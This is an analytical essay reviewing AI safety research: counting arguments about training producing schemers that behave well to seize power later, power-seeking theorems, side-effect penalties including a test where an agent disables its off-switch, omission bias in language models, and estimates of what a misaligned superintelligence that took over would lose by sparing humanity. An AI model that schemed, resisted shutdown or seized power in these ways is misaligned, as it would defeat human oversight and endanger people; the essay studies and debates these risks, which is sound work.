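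### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against a counting argument about goals that predicts scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue its own aims later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in a report. It holds that a very wide range of aims could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that behaves well sincerely needs quite specific ones. There would therefore be more possible schemers, so training would probably produce one.

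Belrose and Pope respond with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems, each with two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to answer them all while getting the 992 right has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways get most of the other problems wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should be hopeless at addition, but such networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

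Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these had settings close to those of a good network, yet in one case ordinary training ended at none of them and produced a network that was right about 98.5% of the time on new examples. This shows that training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the training examples.

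Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility. They point out that someone could use the principle to give any event a 50% chance by dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't". They conclude that the probability of an AI spontaneously becoming a schemer is perhaps 0.1% or less.

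The parody is a strong reply to anyone who thinks of training as a random draw. But refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is improbable. To justify a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%, Belrose and Pope need evidence that training avoids schemers. They offer some briefly. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly when it saw a chance to escape.

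Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that the parody counts patterns of answers when it should count the programs or network settings that produce them. Suppose a program has 20 bits. A general rule for addition takes 5 of them, and the other 15 can hold any values without affecting the answers, so 32,768 programs contain the rule. Memorising the examples takes 15 bits, which leaves only 5 to decide what happens on new problems, so 32 programs memorise. Programs with the general rule therefore outnumber those that memorise by about a thousand to one. Hubinger concludes that a proper counting argument predicts that networks will learn to add, so their success is not evidence against counting.

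A reader commenting on the essay asked what the counting still added. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but a guess close to 60% is very likely to be right. Once some possibilities are much more probable than others, we can infer little from how many there are. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, replied that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a simpler program leaves more bits free. He added that the simplest goal would probably be something like maximising blackness, which would be terrible for people.

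Hubinger's count is sound, but his argument relies almost entirely on the claim that training favours short programs. To apply it to the human world, one has to show that a short program would lead to a goal people couldn't survive, and the number of possible goals alone doesn't show that.

Carlsmith defended a more modest argument. If you know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to think he probably went to a Chinese one. If you then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, you have seen that the method can fail. Carlsmith doesn't think this should make you confident that Bob avoided Chinese food. He asks what Belrose and Pope would do instead when they know very little. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer,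 almost everybody would give any particular resident a low probability of being the murderer.

Carlsmith also accepts that such an argument is only a starting point. If you learn that Bob hates Chinese food, the number of Chinese restaurants stops mattering. Similarly, good evidence about the goals that training favours would quickly outweigh a count of possible goals. He and his critics therefore agree about what evidence would settle the question, and differ mostly over how worried to be until we have it.

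*You Are What You Eat* (2025) follows this advice by examining which solutions training favours, instead of treating them all as equally likely. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that agrees with them on most training examples may be simpler for a network to learn. The paper argues that this could happen even if only the behaviour the developers wanted would fit the data perfectly. If so, the success of networks at addition is less reassuring, because human values may not have a short rule as addition does.

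### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals would lead an AI to seek power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They take any set of rewards and look at what happens when they shuffle those rewards among the possible states of the world, rather than assuming that every goal is equally likely.

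Suppose a robot faces two doors. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. The other leads to a room where it can choose one of three states and stay there forever. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in the room. The robot should therefore avoid the shutdown door in those 18 cases, and the count would be the same for any four different rewards.

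The theorem is much more general. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains it in terms of copies. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states relabelled, and the robot can't reach either set of states any other way. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards make the first action best as make the second best. Turner and colleagues also prove that states with more options usually give an agent more power, defined roughly as the average reward it could get from then on by acting as well as possible.

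The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that acts perfectly, and a goal that adds up rewards over time while counting later ones for less. More importantly, "most" refers to ways of shuffling the rewards, not to most of the AIs that companies are likely to build. The theorem would still hold if every company trained its AIs to shut down on request, because those AIs would have one of the rarer arrangements of rewards.

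Thorstad suggests that designers could also change what the theorem predicts by replacing the single shutdown state with a network of connected states, which he calls Dreamland. With five states behind the shutdown door and three in the room, the highest reward would be behind the door in five cases out of eight. It is doubtful that this would make a real AI safer, since the AI might not care about any of the new states. If it didn't, the count would change without changing the AI's behaviour, which is a good reason not to rely on the count.

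Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems don't show an AI would take enough power to ruin humanity. Money is useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent could also seek power in Turner's sense to save the whales. Turner and colleagues suggest that AIs which plan far enough ahead would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but this is a conjecture.

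The theorem may favour keeping people at first, because sparing them keeps the AI's options open. Thorstad cites a similar point from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with. The case for sparing people changes if they might switch the AI off, or if it loses resources by waiting.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right about these theorems while making fewer assumptions. He lets an agent have any preferences over final outcomes and face any finite series of choices and chance events. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he assigns values to outcomes at random. No set of values is ruled out in advance, and swapping the values of any two outcomes gives a set that is equally likely.

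This is the principle of indifference again, so the result depends on how we list the outcomes. If the only outcomes are that people live or that people die, each has a 1 in 2 chance of being the agent's favourite. If we divide the second into 99 outcomes, each with a different kind of factory built where people used to be, the chance that survival is the favourite falls to 1 in 100. Tarsney's way of representing ignorance is reasonable once we have a list, but it doesn't determine which list to use.

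He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but in many situations nobody can say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about what it wants. For example, a key to a library and a key to a workshop each open things that the other doesn't. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would be in the best position whatever its goals were.

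A superintelligence deciding what to do with the whole Earth would already have near-total control over it. Tarsney's argument could help explain why it took control, but not what it would do with people once they could no longer take control back. By then it could bring about almost any outcome it wanted, including one with people in it.

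## Whether an AI's goals would refer to the world it finds

Whether a superintelligence's goals included an Earth with people on it would depend on how its makers designed and trained it. Some goals, such as making paperclips, are the same on any planet. Others refer to whatever the AI finds when it starts work. Homeowners give a house-sitter this kind of goal when they ask for the house to be looked after without listing everything in it.

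People giving instructions usually don't say what should stay the same. Someone who asks a robot to fetch a parcel from the hall won't think to add that it should leave the vase, the cat and the wiring as they are. AI researchers have known about a similar difficulty, the frame problem, since John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. A person who tells a machine what an action changes must also somehow tell it about everything the action leaves the same.

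### Inferring wishes from an intact vase

Anyone who finds a house of cards on a table knows not to knock it over, even without being told. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) attributes this to the effort somebody put into building it, which they wouldn't have made unless they cared about it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried to give robots this kind of common sense. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. The shortest route goes through a vase, which Alice forgets to mention. But she has been walking around the room for a while and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

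Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Alice cares about the vase. If she does, there is a 95% chance that it would still be intact, and if she doesn't, there is only a 20% chance. When the robot sees the intact vase, the chance that she cares rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 83\%.$$

The room also has a carpet, but it would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it, so the robot learns almost nothing about whether she does.

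The full method works in a similar way. The robot describes the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and gives each one a weight for how much Alice likes or dislikes it. For any set of weights *θ*, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state, *s*<sub>0</sub>, by adding up the probabilities of all the histories *h* that end there:

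$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{h \text{ ending in } s_0} p(h \mid \theta).$$

It then looks for the weights that make this probability highest. It assumes that Alice nearly always takes an action that is much better for her than the others, but chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good. It combines the inferred weights with the ones in its instructions, so it still goes to the purple door but walks around the vase.

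Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others in tiny simulated worlds. One only followed its instructions. Another lost points for any change to the features it found at the start. The third lost points for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| Test | Instructions only | Avoids any change | Keeps states reachable | Infers Alice's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
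| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions mention it | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions omit it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
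| Vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, Alice's robot found two apples in a basket and started picking more, because, as Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* explains, someone must have put the apples there. In the battery tests, one of Alice's two batteries was missing and the train was running, so the robot concluded that she was happy to use up batteries.

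The method failed once, in a way that would also matter on the Earth. The robot broke the last vase because Alice's own route had never gone near it, so the vase's survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken the vase. But people have never had a chance to switch off the Sun, so its continued existence is no evidence that they want it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need in the atmosphere but didn't put there, so a robot using this method wouldn't infer that they want it.

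The method also assumes that the room is roughly how Alice wants it. This is reasonable for a living room but less so for a planet, where many people live with malaria or poor housing. An AI that inferred what people want from the state of the world might conclude that they had chosen these things. It could avoid some of these mistakes by considering how hard malaria is to eliminate, but it would need a good model of what people can and can't do.

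Nevertheless, the method reverses part of the argument from the drive, in which the rarity of the human world makes it less likely to survive. Alice's robot has a reason to leave alone any arrangement that is unlikely to come about by accident, since somebody probably went to some trouble to make it. A superintelligence could tell from a single street that people had wanted it there.

However, an AI that inferred what people wanted wouldn't have to want the same things. Alice's robot avoids the vase only because its designers added her preferences to its goal. An AI that maximised paperclips could make the same inference about the street and use it to predict which buildings people would defend.

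Even Alice's robot doesn't value her vase in Cohen's sense, as the particular thing it is. It only counts broken vases, so swapping the vase her grandmother gave her for another intact one wouldn't register as a loss. The robot looks at the existing world to find out what Alice likes, but its resulting goal is about vases in general.

Shah and colleagues called their assumptions unrealistic because they gave the robot its list of features and told it exactly how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed both assumptions by having the system learn the features and learn to work backwards from the present. In a physics simulation, the system could reproduce a specific skill after seeing a single moment of somebody performing it. This is impressive, but inferring what eight billion people want is much harder.

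### Penalties for changing things

Designers could instead penalise an AI for changing things, even if it has no idea who wants them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent the following score at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here *r* is the reward for doing the task, *d* measures how far the state after the agent's action is from a baseline state, *s′*, and *β* controls how much that distance matters. This goal resembles the history-based goal that protected the old town, except that the penalty can grow with the size of the change.

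Suppose a robot gets 10 points for crossing a room by the shortest route, which would break a vase, and 9 for going around it. If breaking the vase has a penalty of 5, the robot goes around. If the robot can earn 50 points by making an omelette, it still does so with a penalty of 5 for breaking the eggs. The penalty prevents easily avoided damage without making the robot useless.

Choosing the baseline is the hard part. If it is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent loses points when anybody else changes something. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible. With two of the three measures of change they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An AI that used the same baseline for the whole Earth might stop people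 from eating, growing up or having children.

The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the agent had never done anything. This solves the sushi problem, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. A doctor who followed this rule might cure a patient and then feel obliged to kill them. In a second test, a vase was about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent got a reward for rescuing it. In many versions, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counted as a change.

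Krakovna and colleagues got better results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised for a change only once. The agent also has to predict the delayed effects of its actions, or it could put a vase on the belt and lose no points when the vase broke later. But doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so this baseline gives it no reason to avoid spilling coffee on the seats. An AI that already runs most of the world's industry poses a similar danger. If its factories would keep expanding into farmland without any further decision, the AI would not be penalised for letting them.

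This baseline also moves as the world changes. An AI that demolishes a city is penalised once, and from then on it has to preserve the ruins. Bader's towns had the same problem, because a replacement got its own bonus as soon as it existed.

### How much damage counts as a lot?

The simplest way to measure a change is to ask whether the agent could get back to the baseline. But this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because neither can be undone. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss over every possible state:

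$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big).$$

*R(x; s)* measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, and |*S*| is the number of states.

Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75.

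This is an improvement, but it works less well with more vases. In a room with a hundred, breaking the first still makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. After ten broken vases the penalty is over 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. This happens because the penalty gives every state the same weight, as the drive calculation did with configurations. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but designers would again have to tell the AI what matters.

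Relative reachability protects less as an AI becomes more capable. In one version of the measure, a state that takes *N* steps to reach has a reachability of 0.99<sup>N</sup>. If a superintelligence could rebuild a demolished town atom for atom in ten steps, the reachability of the old town would fall only from 1 to about 0.90. The version that ignores how long the rebuilding takes would impose no penalty. A measure based on reachability treats the original town and the rebuilt one as the same state, whereas Cohen's followers would say that the first inhabitants were dead and that their copies were no substitute.

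Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by asking how well the agent could pursue other goals. This is called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't try to achieve. Let *Q*<sub>i</sub>*(s, a)* be the best score it could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

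$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Suppose the agent could score 10, 10 and 20 on three extra goals if it did nothing, and 4, 10 and 26 after pushing a crate into a corner. The penalty adds the sizes of these changes, 6 + 0 + 6 = 12. Turner and colleagues divide this by 40, the total score when the agent does nothing, and multiply by a weight, usually 0.67. The agent therefore loses about 0.2 points for pushing the crate. It gets only 1 point for finishing its task, so it will look for another way around the crate.

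The penalty applies to gains as well as losses because the agent might otherwise resist being switched off. In one test, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled an off-switch. Disabling the switch made it better able to pursue almost every other goal, so an agent penalised only for losses disabled it. An agent penalised for both gains and losses left the switch alone. It also passed the other four tests, including one that required it to avoid bumping into a person. An agent with no penalty passed two of the five.

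The extra goals could be random. Turner and colleagues usually used thirty, but found that five were enough. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things. In a factory, for example, a broken machine hinders almost anything one might want to do. An AI could therefore leave much of the world intact without knowing what any of it was for.

It is less clear that this would protect people from a superintelligence. In the tests, the agent was about as powerful as a person pushing crates around a small room. A superintelligence with its own robots might be able to pursue thirty random goals almost as well without people as with them. Penalising gains in power would be a better safeguard, because replacing a city with factories would make the AI better able to pursue many goals. But this safeguard would be weaker if the AI already had so much power that one more city made little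 difference.

The size of the penalty matters too. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with a penalty weight above 1 never finished its task. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of *β* between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure the agent couldn't see. This is a sensible way to tune a program in a simulation, but nobody could test a range of values this way on a superintelligence in charge of the Earth.

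*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea for AI systems based on language models. It replaces the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as weaker AI models, and automatically raises the penalty after harmful actions and lowers it after safe ones. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, this keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. That guarantee is useful for a coding assistant that makes thousands of small decisions, but not for an AI whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.

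### Do language models prefer to leave things alone?

Any respect a language model has for existing things may come from the human writing it was trained on rather than from a formula an engineer wrote.

Two human biases could matter here. Status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord's test is meant to detect, might lead someone to save an old theatre from demolition. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive biases in language models, describes omission bias as a tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. Someone with this bias might refuse to demolish the theatre but also do nothing to stop a crew already on its way. The choice between baselines is similar. An AI that compares the world with how it started would protect the theatre, while one that compares it with what would have happened anyway would let the crew carry on.

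A model that declines to demolish a theatre might like the theatre, or it might just prefer to do nothing. The preference for doing nothing, called omission bias, is easy to mistake for a view about the outcome. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by giving models two versions of each dilemma. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's permission, and the model must decide whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must decide whether to stop them.

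A model should answer yes and then no if its goal is to end the deer's suffering, and no and then yes if its goal is to keep the deer alive. If it answers no both times, it lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so its answers seem to depend more on avoiding intervention than on what happens to the deer. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, and they call the opposite pattern, two yeses, action bias.

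They began with 680 difficult dilemmas and turned 657 of them into usable pairs. To find the most contentious ones, they had a language model answer each pair as five different moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a follower of Kant. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of the philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They then gave these pairs to eight models, which had to answer yes or no without explanation.

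| Model | No both times | Yes both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
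| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

On average, the models answered no both times in 30% of the pairs, but Lee and colleagues had picked dilemmas likely to produce the bias. The average was about 17% for pairs drawn at random from all 657. The researchers also tested five other models on the 218 pairs and found rates from 6.0% for GPT-4o to 25.2% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 17.9%.

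An earlier study, published in 2025 by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, used only 13 pairs but also tested people. According to Lee and colleagues, it found that language models had a stronger omission bias than humans did.

So language models do seem to prefer not intervening, though this preference varies a great deal between them. This is weak evidence that a superintelligence would leave people alone. The models were answering questions about deer, debts and medicine, and their answers had no consequences. They had nothing to gain by saying yes, whereas a superintelligence might gain a whole planet's resources. The bias would also protect people only while their survival was the default, because a model that answers no both times would not stop a project that was already going to destroy a city.

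An experiment closer to the question would use the two towns from earlier. A model could decide whether to replace an old town's inhabitants with slightly happier people and, in a separate conversation, whether to replace the happier people with the old town's inhabitants. If it favoured the happier people both times, it would be judging the towns only by how good they were. If it kept whichever town was already there, it would be giving weight to what exists. Experimenters would also have to vary who was about to act, to rule out omission bias. Even a model that always spared the existing town might be giving the answer its makers had rewarded, and might behave differently if it actually had the power to replace people.

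How AI agents treat real property is better evidence than what they say about imaginary towns, but it can be just as hard to interpret. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. Suppose the agent wipes the whole drive, including family photographs. It may have mistaken the photographs for part of the virus, or thought the owner had a backup. These would be failures of knowledge, and a more capable AI would make fewer of them. It would be more worrying if the agent knew the photographs were irreplaceable and deleted them because that was the quickest way to finish. Investigators would need to know what the agent believed at the time, and they couldn't learn that from the empty drive alone. An agent that always asks before deleting anything is also hard to interpret, because it might value the files or might just have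 learned that users complain.

### Would these habits survive greater capability?

An optimist could point out that nobody set out to give language models an omission bias. If the models picked it up from human writing, they may have picked up other human attitudes too, including Nesov's reluctance to let a civilisation of octopuses die out. People have written a great deal about saving old buildings, endangered species and dying languages, and have written with regret about the ones they destroyed. A model that learned to predict this writing would at least have to understand why people care about what already exists, and might come to care about it too.

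But the bias may instead have come from companies training models to be cautious, because learning to refuse dangerous requests might make a model say no more often. Lee and colleagues didn't examine which stage of training produced the bias, so their results don't show whether it is a value learned from human writing or a habit of caution.

Omission bias was weaker in the larger model of each family. In Llama, it fell from 49.1% to 11.0%. There are only three such pairs, and Lee and colleagues warn against treating the pattern as a general law, because the models may also differ in how companies trained them. The larger models were mostly more consistent about which outcome they preferred, and they were no more destructive. Whether that consistency would be good or bad for people depends on whether the preferred outcome includes them. A more capable AI may be less likely to spare humanity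 merely because it would rather not act, so its view of humanity would matter more.

Thinking for longer has mixed effects. When Lee and colleagues asked the eight models to reason step by step, the average rate of omission bias fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, but action bias rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. When they instead asked each model to give a first answer and then argue against it, omission bias rose to 40.4%. It rose to 56.7% when the models had to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma before answering, even though this might be expected to make the inconsistency obvious. Lee and colleagues think that models that commit early to doing nothing may use the rest of their reasoning to justify it.

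These results suggest that the habit is shallow, since a few extra sentences of instructions could halve it or nearly double it. They don't support the simple claim that reflection removes it. People would take a great risk by relying on such an easily changed habit to restrain a superintelligence. A deeper attachment to existing things might be more stable, but these experiments weren't designed to detect one.

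A superintelligence would also know the arguments of Bostrom and Ord, Cohen, and Nebel about preferring what exists. Whether it kept such a preference after considering them could depend on whether it cared about the existing things themselves or had been following a rule of thumb.

The difference could matter if the AI built a more capable successor. An AI that cared about the people it found would want its successor to care about them too, because otherwise the successor might kill them. An AI that merely disliked doing harm itself would have less reason to worry about this. It might build a successor without that dislike, do nothing while the successor cleared the Earth, and believe it had never harmed anyone.

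## How much caring is enough, given the price

An AI could think that almost anything would be a better use of the Earth than people, and still keep them. It would only have to want people to survive more than it wanted whatever it would lose by sparing them. Similarly, someone may think a spider is a poor use of a corner of the shed but leave it there because they care so little about the corner. If the AI would lose little enough by keeping humanity, even a preference for doing so that was very weak beside its other preferences might be sufficient.

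### The price of the Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky's 2024 comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 comes from a short calculation. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of about 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres. The Earth catches the light that falls on a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres, so its share is

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4\times10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.5\times10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5\times10^{-10},$$

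or a little under half a billionth. In about a seventieth of a second, the whole Sun gives off as much light as the Earth receives in a year. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77.

Keeping people alive without the rest of nature could take much less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is around 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This assumes the AI could turn power into food without loss. Keeping the whole planet habitable might take slightly more than the equivalent of $77, because the AI's solar collectors would give off heat. One reader pointed out that the Earth could receive about as much energy from this infrared as it does from sunlight, so the AI would have to direct the heat elsewhere or build a shield.

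Suppose the AI's utility is the share of the Sun's output it captures, plus a bonus *b* if the Earth keeps its sunlight. The AI spares the Earth if

$$(1 - 4.5\times10^{-10}) + b > 1,$$

which is true whenever *b* is above 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. It would therefore be enough for the AI to care about the Earth half a billionth as much as it cares about everything else it could do with the Sun. But if *b* is zero, the AI takes the light however low the price is. The sum supports Yudkowsky's claim that the size of the Solar System wouldn't protect people from an AI with no regard for them, but it also shows how little regard would change the result.

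In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a reader asked whether humanity might matter no more to a superintelligence than one stranger does to a billionaire. Nesov agreed that how little preservation would require helps only up to a point, but argued that humanity as a whole is a more salient cause than one person asking a billionaire for money.

Another reader thought Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong request. Suppose you founded a company that made $77 a year. Arnault took it over, built it into one that makes $170 billion a year, and left you with nothing. You then ask him for a pension of $77 a year so that you don't starve. The reader expected the real Arnault to agree, since you would only be asking for what you had before. This is a better comparison, because people already have the Earth's sunlight. But it relies on Arnault's sense of fairness, and the reader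 admitted that a superintelligence might not have one.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them even if it had plenty of other resources. He added that making an AI care a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the post had skipped the main question. He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain.

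Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People would happily spend more than that on many things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He suspected most minds have messy preferences, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make complete indifference nearly certain.

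He developed this argument in another exchange with Soares. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to study, and he thinks they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. He would therefore be surprised if AIs were a million times less kind. A mind with many loosely connected preferences is also more likely to have at least one kind preference. For example, if an AI had a million independent preferences and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be over 99.99%.

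The same calculation applies to cruelty, though. Another participant asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to respecting weak agents wouldn't also devote a trillionth to enjoying their suffering. Christiano replied that he was only arguing against the claim that AIs would be too indifferent to do anything but use people for their atoms.

Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but doubted that the result would be good for the humans who exist. He compared such an AI to people who set out to preserve nature, then decide to end the suffering of wild animals and adjust everything else to their taste. They might end up with something only loosely based on the original. He said he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become creatures that understood friendship.

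Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument on their book's website, in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They expect an AI's other preferences to distort a small preference for preserving people, so the AI would probably want to edit people. An AI could also interpret a preference for people getting what they want in many ways. For example, it might grant any wish that used little enough energy and matter, and Soares suspects that only very careful people would survive this.

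Christiano answered that people who want to help a creature don't usually insist on help it hates. If it objects, they try something else or leave it alone. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human welfare to notice that people object to being killed. Soares accepted part of this, and said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing people and change them rather than kill them.

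Christiano's reply is convincing for an AI that cares what people want, because people can say clearly that they want to live. That doesn't help if the AI instead cares about something similar, such as having human-like creatures around, because it could use its billionth of resources on creatures it preferred to us.

### Software copies, living people and an intact Earth

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how much AIs would give up by keeping different parts of the human world. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and want to expand their industry as fast as possible. If nothing restrained it, this expansion would kill everyone.

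Nesov estimates that an AI that preserved the human world would lose more through delay than through giving up sunlight. If the AI can reach four billion galaxies with about a hundred billion stars each, the Earth's sunlight is only about 10<sup>-30</sup> of the energy available to it. But the universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, and Nesov estimates that the AI would lose one galaxy for every few years of delay. If it loses one every three years, a one-year delay loses a third of a galaxy out of four billion, or about 8 parts in 100 billion. A one-month delay loses about 7 parts in a trillion.

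| What the AI keeps | What it has to do | Greenblatt's estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|
| People as software | Scan everyone before the Earth becomes unlivable | Perhaps a trillionth of its resources, or less |
| Living people | Build shelters and move everyone into them | Probably well under a billionth, with a delay of less than a month |
| An intact Earth | Do more of its expansion in space | More than shelters, but probably still under a billionth, with a delay of less than a year |

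In the comments, Greenblatt said that scanning everyone would probably take about as long as moving everyone into shelters. If so, preserving living people might not require much more of the AI than preserving software copies. Once the AI had spread further, even giving humanity its own star would use a negligible share of the AI's resources.

An AI that cared only slightly might still choose the option that used the fewest resources. One reader thought it would prefer to store people as scans, because it could sell these to the widest range of aliens or use them to rebuild the Solar System later. Greenblatt counts scanning someone without their consent as death, unless they would accept it after thinking it over. He finds it fairly natural for an AI that respected people's wishes to keep them physically alive, since this would take so few extra resources. That seems right for an AI with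 this motive, but an AI that only wanted to collect human minds would have no reason to spend resources on bodies.

Soares's post also argued that an AI would have to worry about people building a rival superintelligence. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that even several superintelligent police officers for every human would use few resources compared with keeping that human alive. People guarded this closely would hardly direct their own affairs, however.

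Delay would lose the AI much more value if it were impatient. Suppose it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, which is very mild impatience by human standards. A month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of the total value, more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also gain less from a slow takeover and be more willing to accept a deal instead.

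Competition could also increase how much an AI gives up by preserving the human world. If two AIs were racing to claim the same galaxies, one that stopped for a month to build shelters might lose half of the galaxies to the other. The two could agree to stop together, but only if they trusted each other or could enforce the agreement.

An AI might also care enough to give up the resources needed to keep the human world, but never get around to it. A billionaire could easily return a library book and still fail to do so for years. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations rarely pursue tiny priorities well when those are unrelated to their other work. He thinks it unlikely but plausible that an AI would have the same problem.

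### An amount or a share

One reader objected that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly about something with being willing to devote a small share of one's resources to it. If preserving the Earth means giving up a galaxy, the AI loses a hundred billion stars, even if that is less than a billionth of what it can reach. The reader compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 will buy only peaches unless they want variety, rather than making 1% of their fruit apples.

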